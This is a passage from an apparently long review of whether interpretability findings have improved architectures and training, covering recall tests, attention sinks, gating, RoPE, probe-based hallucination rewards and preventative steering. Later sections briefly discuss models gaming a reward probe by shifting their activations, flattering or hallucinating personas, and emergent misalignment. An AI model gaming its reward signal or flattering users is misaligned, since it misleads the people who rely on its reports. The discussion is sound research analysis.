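The algorithm clearly helped with unfamiliar brackets. It made no useful difference on the other two tasks outside the training range, and it made addition worse within that range. Adding noise to the injected variables damaged the model's answers much more than adding noise in random directions, which shows that the model used these variables. But Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that it stopped representing them properly on inputs very different from those in training. They used one model, three easy tasks and one random seed, so the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence.

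The model's performance on ordinary text hardly changed, which is encouraging for adding more useful algorithms. For addition, however, an engineer can let a language model call a calculator. Vergara-Browne and Soto raise this objection against an earlier system, which handed such tasks to a separate compiled network. Building an algorithm into the model would be worthwhile mainly if the model had to use it partway through another task, and nobody has yet tested that with this method.

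### Tasks that people can specify

Addition is well suited to writing weights by hand because people can say exactly what the right answer is. The rule taught in primary school covers all 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so a programmer can write the weights without any examples and check any answer the network gives.

RASP and ALTA come close to the intermediate language that Lillicrap and Kording imagined, in which a programmer could write a network without training it. But a compiler only translates an algorithm that somebody already has. The line that defines is_x is easy to write because "x" is one token, but nobody can write the equivalent line for is_cat in terms of pixels. The same cat may differ in almost every pixel between shadow and sunlight, and a curled-up cat has a different outline from a running one. People recognise all of these as cats but cannot state the rule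 they use, so they can specify the task only by collecting labelled photographs.

When the task is to continue a text, people usually can't say what the single right answer is. After "She poured the tea into the", a good language model gives some probability to "cup", some to "mug" and a little to "sink". The correct probabilities depend on what people tend to write, so a programmer would have to measure them from text, which is what training already does. ALTA does not support probabilistic outputs, but even if they were added to the language, a programmer would still have to find out which probabilities to write down.

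Some parts of the job have exact rules, such as closing a bracket or copying a name from earlier in the text. Shaw and colleagues suggest giving networks compiled components for arithmetic or copying and letting them learn the rest. The designer of the 36-parameter adder, who found that "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry," wonders about a similar approach.

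## Whether looking inside has produced better architectures

People can also use what they find inside a network to choose a better architecture, and leave the weights to gradient descent. In an early example from 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus studied a network modelled on AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition the year before. They traced neurons' activations back to the pixels that had caused them. The resulting pictures showed that the first layer detected very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that moving its filters four pixels at a time caused artefacts in the second layer.

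Zeiler and Fergus shrank the filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and halved the step. The correct label was then missing from the network's five best guesses for 16.5 per cent of photographs, down from 18.1 per cent. Potts lists this among the clear cases in which interpretability led to improvements. However, an engineer could have found the same change just by trying smaller filters.

### A recall test for language models

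A transformer keeps information about every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text. State-space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, and updating it at each token:

xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

where xᵢ is the state, uᵢ is the current input, and A and B are matrices. In 2022 these models were still clearly worse than transformers at predicting text.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests based on research into induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. One test gives the model a sequence of letters and digits:

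a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a → ?

The letters are keys and the digits are values. The last key is "a", so the answer is 2. Networks with two attention layers always got this right. Two existing state-space models scored 86 and 78 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. On the other test, which asks for the token that followed a special marker, they scored only 36 and 7 per cent. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models had trouble choosing which token to remember based on the one before it, and comparing tokens at different positions.

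They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. In simplified form it computes

Q ⊙ store(shift(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three projections of the input and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. "Shift" is a state-space model that remembers the last few tokens, and "store" is another that can hold information for the whole sequence. Consider a part of the layer that handles the key "a". When the model reads the first 2, the shift part still holds the preceding "a", so the first multiplication lets the 2 into the store. The second multiplication lets it out when "a" appears again.

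H3 scored 99.8 per cent on the recall test. Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million weights on web pages and compared their perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better:

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
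| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 reduced the gap to the transformer from 3.4 points to 0.4. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) calls it the first model to close most of that gap. But the last two rows make the diagnosis look less important. Adding two attention layers improved the older Gated State Spaces model by 4.2 points and left it only 0.2 behind the H3 hybrid. Someone who mixed two kinds of layer without ever running the recall test would have done nearly as well.

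### Models that passed the test and still failed

H3 and similar models could pass the recall test but still had trouble with recall in real text. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models and looked at which tokens the attention-free ones predicted badly. On average, 82 per cent of their disadvantage came from the 6.4 per cent of tokens that complete a rare pair already seen in the text, such as "Rice" after a second "Tim". At around 360 million weights, H3 had a perplexity of 4.81 on these tokens, compared with 1.98 for the transformer.

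The original test was too easy because it used a tiny vocabulary and asked one question, always in the same place. Arora and colleagues proposed a harder version with several questions. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, give this example:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The model has to look back 10 tokens to answer for "A", 8 for "C" and 16 for "B". H3 applies the same filters to every text, so it handles these varying distances inefficiently. Attention compares the actual tokens, so distance matters much less.

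The 2024 paper also introduced Based, an architecture that combines two cheap forms of attention. One is ordinary attention limited to a small window, such as the last 64 tokens. The other is linear attention, which in its simplest form adds each key and value to a running total,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

and reads from that total with the current query. The total never grows, so the model can cover the whole text with fixed memory. The window provides precise local comparisons, which linear attention does poorly.

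| Model (1.3 billion weights) | Perplexity | Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | Answering questions (SQuAD) | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2 | 36.2 | 1.0 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4 | 30.5 | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

Based beat Mamba, which was then the strongest attention-free model, by an average of 6.2 points on three recall tasks. It remained far behind the transformer on FDA. Arora and colleagues also proved that any recurrent model needs a state that grows with the text to solve the multi-query test exactly, so no fixed-memory design can avoid the trade-off altogether.

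H3 and Based are no longer current, but some large commercial models now mix linear and full attention. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a quarter of the layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 use full attention and the rest use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that stores only the difference between a new value and what its memory already returns for that key. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026).

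Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, say that the recall gap motivated both the newer memory updates and the hybrids. They also found that the architecture causes only part of this gap. When they trained a single linear-attention layer directly on the recall task, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Ordinary language-model training leaves much of this capacity unused, perhaps because recall helps predict only 1.7 per cent of the tokens in their data.

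They therefore repeated sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Using both methods for the last fifth of training closed the gap in long-distance recall between these models and a normally trained transformer, but made general text prediction slightly worse. The recall test had correctly shown what the models were bad at, but researchers who responded only by changing the architecture missed a remedy that changed only the training.

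### Spare tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer's tokens are patches of a photograph. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Timothée Darcet and colleagues reported that a few patches in large trained models had activations about ten times as large as the others. These patches were mostly in uninformative areas, such as plain sky.

Probes using one of these patches could identify the subject of the whole photograph much better than probes using an ordinary patch, but they were worse at telling where the patch had been. The model was apparently replacing unneeded local details with information about the whole image.

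Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens, called registers, that do not correspond to any part of the photograph, and discarded them at the end. The abnormal patches disappeared. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent, but the score on a task that uses the model's internal maps to locate objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. The same score fell slightly in another model, OpenCLIP, so cleaner maps do not always make a model more useful.

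Meta kept four registers in DINOv3, released in 2025. That year Nick Jiang and colleagues traced the large activations to a small set of neurons. Moving those neurons' activations to an extra token gave already trained models much of the benefit of registers. This explanation came closer to describing a circuit than the original one did, but registers were already in use by then.

### Attention on the first token

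Something similar happens in language models. An attention head's proportions must add up to 1, even when none of the earlier tokens is relevant. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that in such cases heads often put much of their attention on the first few tokens, which the paper called attention sinks. Every later position can attend to these tokens, so training can easily turn them into sinks.

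This explained why a model can fail when an engineer saves memory in long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens. When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and kept only the last 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the last 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

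The resulting method, StreamingLLM, let several existing models process 4 million tokens without further training, up to 22 times faster than recomputing the window at every step. It still dropped everything between the first four tokens and the recent ones, so the models ran stably on long texts but retained no more of them. Of the cases here, this one led most directly from an observation to a working fix.

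A more permanent remedy is to let a head do nothing. One version, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Evan Miller, adds 1 to the denominator when attention scores are turned into proportions. Suppose a head gives four irrelevant tokens scores of −5 each. Ordinarily each gets a quarter of the attention, because only the differences between scores matter. The exponential of −5 is about 0.0067, so with the extra 1 the four tokens together get about 2.6 per cent. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a learned version.

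Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team chose another version. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

where X is the current token's representation, W is a learned matrix and σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.02, the head contributes almost nothing at that position. They compared over 30 variants, many of them in a model with 15 billion weights, and included larger models without gates as controls:

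| Change | Extra weights (millions) | Perplexity | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| 16 more query heads | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 | not reported |
| Gate on every number in the output | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| One gate per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% |
| Gate on the values before mixing | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 | 29.7% |

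The second and third rows have the same number of extra weights, so size alone cannot explain the gain. A single gate per head, with hardly any extra weights, worked nearly as well as the full version. Gates also made training more stable. In one setting, the ordinary model failed to train at a high learning rate, while the gated model got its best result at that rate.

These results do not establish that removing the sink caused the improvement. Gating the values left 29.7 per cent of attention on the first token and still provided more than three quarters of the full gate's perplexity gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the nonlinearity the gate adds between two matrices that would otherwise be equivalent to a single matrix, and to gate values that are mostly close to zero. Their work also began with a puzzle about gates rather than sinks. An earlier design used a gate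 to choose between several experts, and they found that much of the benefit remained when only one expert was left.

Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. Both models scored about 80 on a long-context benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After an adjustment that extended both to 128,000 tokens, the ordinary model scored 31.7 at that length and the gated one scored 58.8. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly to the adjustment, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

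Other researchers agree that gates help but disagree about why. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) interprets the gate as letting a head do nothing without forming a sink, and tests this interpretation with interventions. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) says that researchers still poorly understand how gates act during training. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models with about one million weights, where changing the training objective removed nearly all of the sink.

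Wang separates two possible benefits. A head can abstain by outputting nothing, and it can filter out interference from superposition, which leaves traces of features the head does not need in a value vector. In models of 10 million weights, nearly all the gain came from abstention. At 350 million, filtering lowered the loss by about 0.009 and abstention by about 0.010, although the second figure is very uncertain. The idea of filtering came from superposition, a concept in mechanistic interpretability, and Wang could build and test it separately, but filtering and abstention together improved perplexity by only about 2 per cent.

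Some large models nevertheless use the gate. Qwen3.5 uses it in its full-attention layers, according to *What Broke & Why*, and Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 does too.

### Telling a transformer where tokens are

Attention ignores word order unless the model also encodes each token's position. Early transformers did this by adding a separate vector for each position. A model with learned vectors for positions 1 to 2,048 has no vector for position 2,049, and more computation does not supply one.

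Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If the angle is 10 degrees per token, vectors at positions 2 and 5 turn by 20 and 50 degrees, and those at positions 102 and 105 turn by 1,020 and 1,050. The difference is 30 degrees in both cases, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart they are, not on where they are in the text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that current language models typically use RoPE.

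Xiao and colleagues cite research in which RoPE did badly on texts longer than those used in training, and they found that a rival method, ALiBi, also broke down on much longer texts. In 2023, Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta traced RoPE's problem to attention scores that could become enormous at distances that did not occur in training. They addressed it by compressing the positions to fit the range used in training. For example, a model trained on 2,048 tokens can process 8,192 if every position is divided by four, so that position 8,000 becomes 2,000. The model then needs a little more training to adapt to fractional positions. YaRN, which Qiu and colleagues used to extend their models, refines this method.

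Position squeezing is a good example for Potts's argument because it came from studying why trained models failed. RoPE is a weaker example because Su and colleagues derived it from a mathematical requirement that a match depend only on distance. That requirement is also a human assumption about language, though a very general one.

Some designers have since dropped the assumption. Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3 uses no positional encoding and that its developers advertise a context of one million tokens. In its linear layers, the influence of older tokens gradually fades, which already gives those layers information about order. Rizwan and colleagues add that the developers published benchmark scores at this length but no measurements of where the model's attention goes.

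### Recent designs that start from a diagnosis

In 2025 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu introduced Canon layers. A Canon layer computes a weighted sum of the representations of the current token and the three before it, then adds the result to the current token's representation. An ordinary transformer needs attention even to pass information from one token to the next, as in the first step of an induction head. A Canon layer does this directly with very few weights.

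Allen-Zhu compared architectures on artificial tasks because random variation can hide real differences between architectures in the training runs an academic laboratory can afford. On these tasks, Canon layers roughly doubled the number of reasoning steps a transformer could handle. They also made transformers without positional encodings perform as well as those with RoPE. Artificial tasks make the causes of such differences clearer, but H3's history is a reason to be careful about relying on them.

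Interpretability researchers had found that a language model needs several early layers to combine the tokens of a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" into one concept. DeepSeek's researchers reasoned that the model was computing something it could look up instead, so they designed Engram (2026). It takes the last two or three tokens, retrieves a stored vector for that combination from a very large table, and uses a gate to control how much of the vector to add.

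The researchers compared a 27-billion-weight model containing Engram with an ordinary model that had the same number of weights and used the same computation per token. The model with Engram scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, and 2.4 points higher on mathematics. On a test of finding several facts in a long text, it scored 97.0, compared with 84.2 for the ordinary model. The researchers then looked inside again and found that its early layers resembled later layers of the ordinary model, as they would if the table had taken over some of the early layers' work. This resemblance is better evidence for the diagnosis than the benchmark scores alone. However, the researchers might have tried the table even without looking inside a model first, since language models based on counts of short word sequences are much older than neural ones.

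In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested human knowledge and extra weights separately to see which produced a gain. They add log σ(M) to the attention scores, where M is a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. An entry of 5 changes almost nothing, while an entry of −5 reduces the attention between two tokens by a factor of about 150. People fill in the table to match the task, for example by letting digits of the same place value attend to each other, and training can then adjust it.

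The simplest task is to multiply two numbers, x₀ and x₁, that are each 1 or −1, after training on only three of the four combinations. On those three, x₀x₁ equals the simpler formula x₀ + x₁ − 1. On the missing case, where both numbers are −1, the product is 1 but the simpler formula gives −3. An ordinary transformer learned the simpler formula every time.

| Mask | Correct on the unseen case |
|---|---|
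| None | 0% |
| Learnable, random start | 0% |
| Learnable, all zeros | 0% |
| Designed by people, fixed | 80% |
| Designed by people, learnable | 100% |

The random and all-zero masks have as many extra weights as the last one, so the gain came from the human design. Each kind had only five runs, so the fixed mask's 80 per cent means that one run failed. Ma and colleagues also tried building the same pattern into the starting values of the query and key weights, but training mostly erased it.

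Masks also reduced the amount of data needed for arithmetic. After training on 0.4 per cent of all three-digit additions, an ordinary transformer got 1 per cent of the rest completely right, while a masked one got 60 per cent right. The ordinary transformer also improved as the training set grew, much as Sutton would predict. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, a fixed mask that favoured nearby patches raised accuracy from 77.3 to 79.8 per cent, and letting training adjust the mask raised accuracy to 82.1 per cent.

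These masks come from knowledge of the task, though, not from studying a trained network. Ma and colleagues admit that designers need to know the right pattern in advance, which is reasonable to expect for arithmetic but much less so for language.

### How much the analysis contributed

Some of these changes came from findings about circuits. Others came from ordinary diagnosis, such as sorting errors by type or plotting where attention goes. Only one line of work behind the designs now in wide use started from a circuit. It led from induction heads to recall tests, H3 and today's hybrids. Even in that line, *Zoology* traces recall tests to 1969, long before anyone described an induction head, and the most useful later step, tracing most of the gap to recall, required only sorting errors by type.

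Zhang and colleagues complain that much mechanistic interpretability research aims at scientific discovery and leaves improving models underexplored. This seems true of architecture. Plots of activations and attention led to registers and StreamingLLM, and fuller explanations of the mechanisms came later. These examples provide little evidence that the slower work of reverse-engineering circuits leads to better architectures.

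By comparison, people found some other designs by trial. The Qwen researchers chose their gate by comparing many variants. It multiplies one signal by another, much as Shazeer's unexplained GLU variants do in another part of the transformer.

Automated search has also produced one of the same ideas as analysis. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary algorithm to look for better transformers. The algorithm repeatedly altered the program that defines the model and kept the versions that trained best. Most of the improvement in the winning design, Primer, came from squaring the output of ReLU and from mixing each query, key and value with those of the two preceding tokens. At 500 million weights, Primer needed about a quarter of the original design's training computation.

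The second change closely resembles a Canon layer and the shift step that Fu and colleagues put into H3 after studying recall. Gated DeltaNet also contains a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. The search used no knowledge of induction heads, yet it found much the same component as people who had studied them. Analysis explains why the component helps and where else to try it, but the search discovered it without that analysis, by training a great many models.

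Nobody has given two teams the same budget and let only one of them look inside its models, an experiment that would settle how much analysis contributes. The published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely write up a diagnosis that led to no improvement.

### Where most of the progress came from

Even the successful changes here are small compared with the overall improvement in training methods. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this by removing important innovations from small models and measuring how much efficiency each had provided. Together, the innovations they tested explained less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other research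 that the rest added less than another factor of 10, for a total under 100.

Most of the remainder depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with increasing amounts of computation. The transformer's advantage grew as computation increased. Suppose an architecture is twice as efficient as its rival at a small scale, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. After five such increases, it is 64 times as efficient. Including effects like this, they could explain a factor of 6,930, mostly due to the change from LSTMs to transformers. Many of the other innovations they tested showed little such growth.

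Architecture therefore accounts for most of the explained progress, but mainly through one change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The transformer's designers wanted a network that could process all the tokens of a training text at once and so make better use of parallel hardware, which fits Sutton's bitter lesson. They did not arrive at the design by studying how LSTMs work internally.

Gundlach's result also means that a gain measured on a small model may be a poor guide to the gain in a large one. The same may be true of short and long training runs. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues' gate lowered perplexity by 0.095 after 400 billion tokens and by 0.050 after 3.5 trillion. The batch size and learning rate also differed between these runs, so the two results don't establish a trend, but a laboratory would need to test such a change at several scales before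 deciding whether to adopt it.

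## Whether knowledge of the internals can direct training

Researchers can also use what they know about a network's internals to change what it learns, without changing its architecture. The most ambitious proposal for doing this is *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 essay by Thomas McGrath, chief scientist at the company Goodfire. McGrath objects that developers now choose their data, train a model, test it and try again without seeing what each example teaches. With intentional design, developers would inspect each update to the weights and choose which parts to keep.

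### Choosing what to learn from one example

McGrath's example is a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic, but it also teaches the model to talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gives each feature in a sparse autoencoder a score, which is the average over all the tokens of

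a × (f · g)

where a is the feature's activation at a token, f is its direction, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. Suppose the text has four tokens, and a pirate feature has an activation of 3 at two of them and 0 at the others. If f · g is −0.2 at both of those tokens, the score is −1.2 divided by 4, or −0.3. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative score means that training would strengthen the feature.

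Language models can label the features automatically. If a developer writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate", a program could find the features with matching labels and discard the part of the update that involves them. McGrath wants a language model to eventually decide which parts to discard for every example, following written principles.

The pirate text also strengthens features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So". McGrath considers these features largely irrelevant. He may be right, but a developer who discards features because they seem irrelevant could easily lose a useful one. "So" might matter in arithmetic, just as "Wait" mattered in the reasoning model that Venhoff and Arcuschin studied.

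McGrath rejects both writing networks by hand and building in human heuristics, though he says people often assume Goodfire wants to do one or the other. He thinks intentional design is on "the right side of the Bitter Lesson" because it applies more computation, in the form of a language model's judgement, to the training procedure itself. This is a fair reply for the arithmetic, which the model still learns from data, but Sutton's objection to built-in human ideas could still apply to the choice of what to reject. The approach also scales only if the tools for labelling features keep up with the models, and McGrath accepts that intentional design can do only as much as progress in interpretability allows.

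The essay says that suitable algorithms exist, but it does not describe them or report a model that learned the arithmetic without the pirate speech. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath said that Goodfire was holding back some of its methods for commercial and safety reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot test the pirate example itself, only published methods that use related ideas. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in the same interview that much of the company's work on adapting customers' models still used more traditional training.

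### Why deleting part of the gradient fails

McGrath says the obvious algorithm, which deletes the part of the gradient that points in the pirate direction and applies the rest, works very poorly because components throughout the network can support pirate speech. If an engineer blocks the change halfway through the network, training can make it in a later layer instead.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose the strength of the pirate accent is u + v, where u and v are weights in different layers that both start at 0. The training text has an accent of strength 1, so the loss is

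(1 − u − v)²

If the engineer blocks every change to u, gradient descent raises v to 1, and the accent comes out at full strength anyway.

McGrath recommends changing the training conditions so that learning the unwanted behaviour no longer lowers the loss. In the example, the engineer could add an accent of strength 1 from outside during training. The loss would then be (1 − 1 − u − v)², which is already 0, so neither weight would change. When the engineer removes the addition after training, the accent disappears.

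Inoculation prompting is the simplest real version of this. Developers tell a model during training to show the unwanted behaviour, and leave the instruction out afterwards. Because the instruction already leads the model to show the behaviour, training does not need to change the weights to produce it. The method requires no knowledge of the network's internals, so it is an important baseline for methods that do.

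### Rewards from a probe

Goodfire's main published result concerns hallucinations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Checking such answers is expensive because a grader has to search the web for each claim. The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a set of Gemma's answers this way, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

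One probe locates each factual claim in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe rates a claim as likely false, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. The training program multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The resulting Gemma model has new weights and can run with or without the probes.

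With the probes running, and with 32 candidate responses to choose from for each suspect claim, Gemma hallucinated 58 per cent less than before:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Changes to the weights alone | 10 |
| Effect of inserted retractions and corrections on the rest of the answer | 35 |
| False claims that the model retracted or corrected | 13 |

Only the first row shows the effect of training on the model's unaided answers. The untrained Gemma also improved a great deal when the probes monitored it and the program inserted retractions and corrections into its answers. Prasad and colleagues describe this improvement as comparable to the 31 per cent reduction that the trained model achieved without insertions. About half of the headline figure could therefore be achieved without training Gemma.

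The complete system still misses many errors. The probes catch 56 of every 100 hallucinations. Of those 56, the model corrects about 12, retracts about 20 and handles the other 24 badly.

The strongest evidence that the internals helped comes from comparing two ways to choose among Gemma's candidate responses. Either the probes scored them, or Gemma read its own responses and rated them from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of its responses that its ratings did not reflect. The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they had learned from Gemini's verdicts and the Gemma judge had not.

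Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost them $3,818, and that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. A full comparison would add the cost of having Gemini label the data for the probes, which the $3,818 leaves out.

The trained model kept most of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.3 to 73.0. Eight other benchmark scores changed by a point or less. McGrath said in the interview that the changes were almost certainly noise. This is doubtful for MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is only about 0.4 points. The model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not reduce its errors by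 making fewer claims.

Training on an internal signal can make the signal less informative, because the network may learn to change its activations without changing its behaviour. Goodfire argues that this depends on how the training is designed. Its reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model in training cannot raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. As a further safeguard, McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. He does not think anyone should use these techniques on frontier models yet, and he said Gemma became incoherent if training continued too long.

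### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering applies the idea of adding the pirate accent from outside to a model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it in Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as flattering the user or making things up. Researchers find a persona vector with contrasting prompts, as in representation engineering. During further training they add the vector to the residual stream:

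h ← h + cv

where h is the activation, v the persona vector and c a strength that the researcher chooses. The model already shows the trait because of the added vector, so gradient descent has less reason to build the trait into the weights. The researchers remove the vector when training is over.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a common problem. When a model learns facts that are new to it, it may also learn to state things it does not know. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, with 20 rephrasings of each. They then compared preventative steering with subtracting the hallucination vector after training, using the strength at which each method brought hallucinations back to their original level:

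| Training | New facts answered correctly | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 6% | original level |
| Ordinary | 93% | not affected by steering |
| Ordinary, vector subtracted afterwards | 37% | substantially worse |
| Vector added during training | 79% | largely preserved |

Chen and Arditi call the side effects of preventative steering minor. That is fair when the alternative is subtracting the vector after training, but the model's accuracy on the new facts was still 14 percentage points lower, and the training was meant to teach those facts. MMLU doesn't measure this loss because it tests what the model knew before the training.

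Results from other researchers are more mixed. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data that encouraged flattery or hallucination. Without steering, the models showed the trait at rates of 89 to 100 per cent. With the strongest steering, the rates ranged from 28 per cent for flattery to 95 per cent for hallucination, both in Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths. The weaker effect may be partly because Tang's group steered only one layer of each model, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer.

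The hallucination vector also affected how often the model gave harmful answers. In Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest steering lowered the success rate of attempts to obtain such answers from 91 to 6 per cent, while hallucination fell only to 70 per cent. Tang and colleagues think the training data had weakened the model's tendency to refuse and that steering partly counteracted this. They ran each experiment once, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the change in refusals was so large that a developer could not safely assume a vector labelled "hallucination" affects only hallucination.

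### Vectors compared with prompts

If a sentence in the prompt works as well as a persona vector, developers have little reason to extract the vector. Aansh Samyani and colleagues compared the two in *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*. In one experiment, they trained Mistral-Small-24B on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and wanted it to learn to answer in French but not Spanish. Adding a Spanish vector during training suppressed Spanish more effectively than the best of six prompting set-ups.

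Another advantage of vectors is that researchers can subtract and combine them. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the model use Spanish much more, while prompts such as "never speak Spanish" had the opposite of the intended effect. When the training data contained three languages, a combination of vectors suppressed two of the languages almost completely and left the third.

Samyani and colleagues found that preventative steering did at least as well as inoculation prompting in all their experiments. The language experiments support this better than the ones on harmful behaviour. A commenter pointed out that the harmful-behaviour experiments used only eight questions, and that in two cases ordinary training produced the unwanted behaviour in just 1.4 and 2.6 per cent of answers. A fall to zero from such low rates could easily be due to chance.

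### Removing a concept or confining it

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept from the activations instead of adding it. The researcher first identifies one or more directions that represent the concept. If d is such a direction, with length 1, each activation becomes

h − (h · d)d

If d is (0, 1), an activation of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The program makes this change both when the network computes its answer and when gradient descent works backwards from the loss. This goes further than deleting part of the gradient, because it also prevents the network from using the removed direction to produce its answer during training. The network may still learn the behaviour through directions the researcher did not identify, as the two-weight example suggests.

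In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with preventative steering, inoculation prompting and a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated questions, using nine set-ups and five families of models. In each set-up, the training data contained one trait the model should learn and one it should not, and the researchers measured both on new questions. Measuring both is sensible because a method that stopped the model from learning anything would also prevent it from learning the unwanted trait.

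On average, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs of the four methods, followed by concept ablation and then the penalty. The results varied considerably between set-ups, and the confidence intervals are wide.

Riché and colleagues also tested their own method, the inoculation adapter. They train a small set of additional weights on examples of the unwanted trait, freeze these weights and attach them to the model. They then train a second set on the real training data and discard the first. On average, the three versions of this method gave better trade-offs than any of the other four methods, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. Random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect, so the adapter worked because it contained the trait.

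In one set-up, the training answers were in French, but a cipher had shifted the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8 places, and so on, so that "chat" became "jpjd". The model was supposed to learn French without learning to write in the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model could not write in the cipher when asked, so the prompt did not account for the cipher in the training answers. All three versions of the adapter taught the model French without reliably teaching it the cipher, although the training data contained no readable French.

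The adapters cast doubt on the idea that such control requires understanding a network's internals. Building one requires examples of the unwanted trait, but not knowledge of where or how the network represents it. The examples can even come from an unrelated collection of texts. Preventative steering and concept ablation both require finding the right direction, and neither did better on average than the adapters.

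Four of the nine set-ups call for some caution because they concern emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that this effect is sensitive to small details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. The French cipher does not have this problem.

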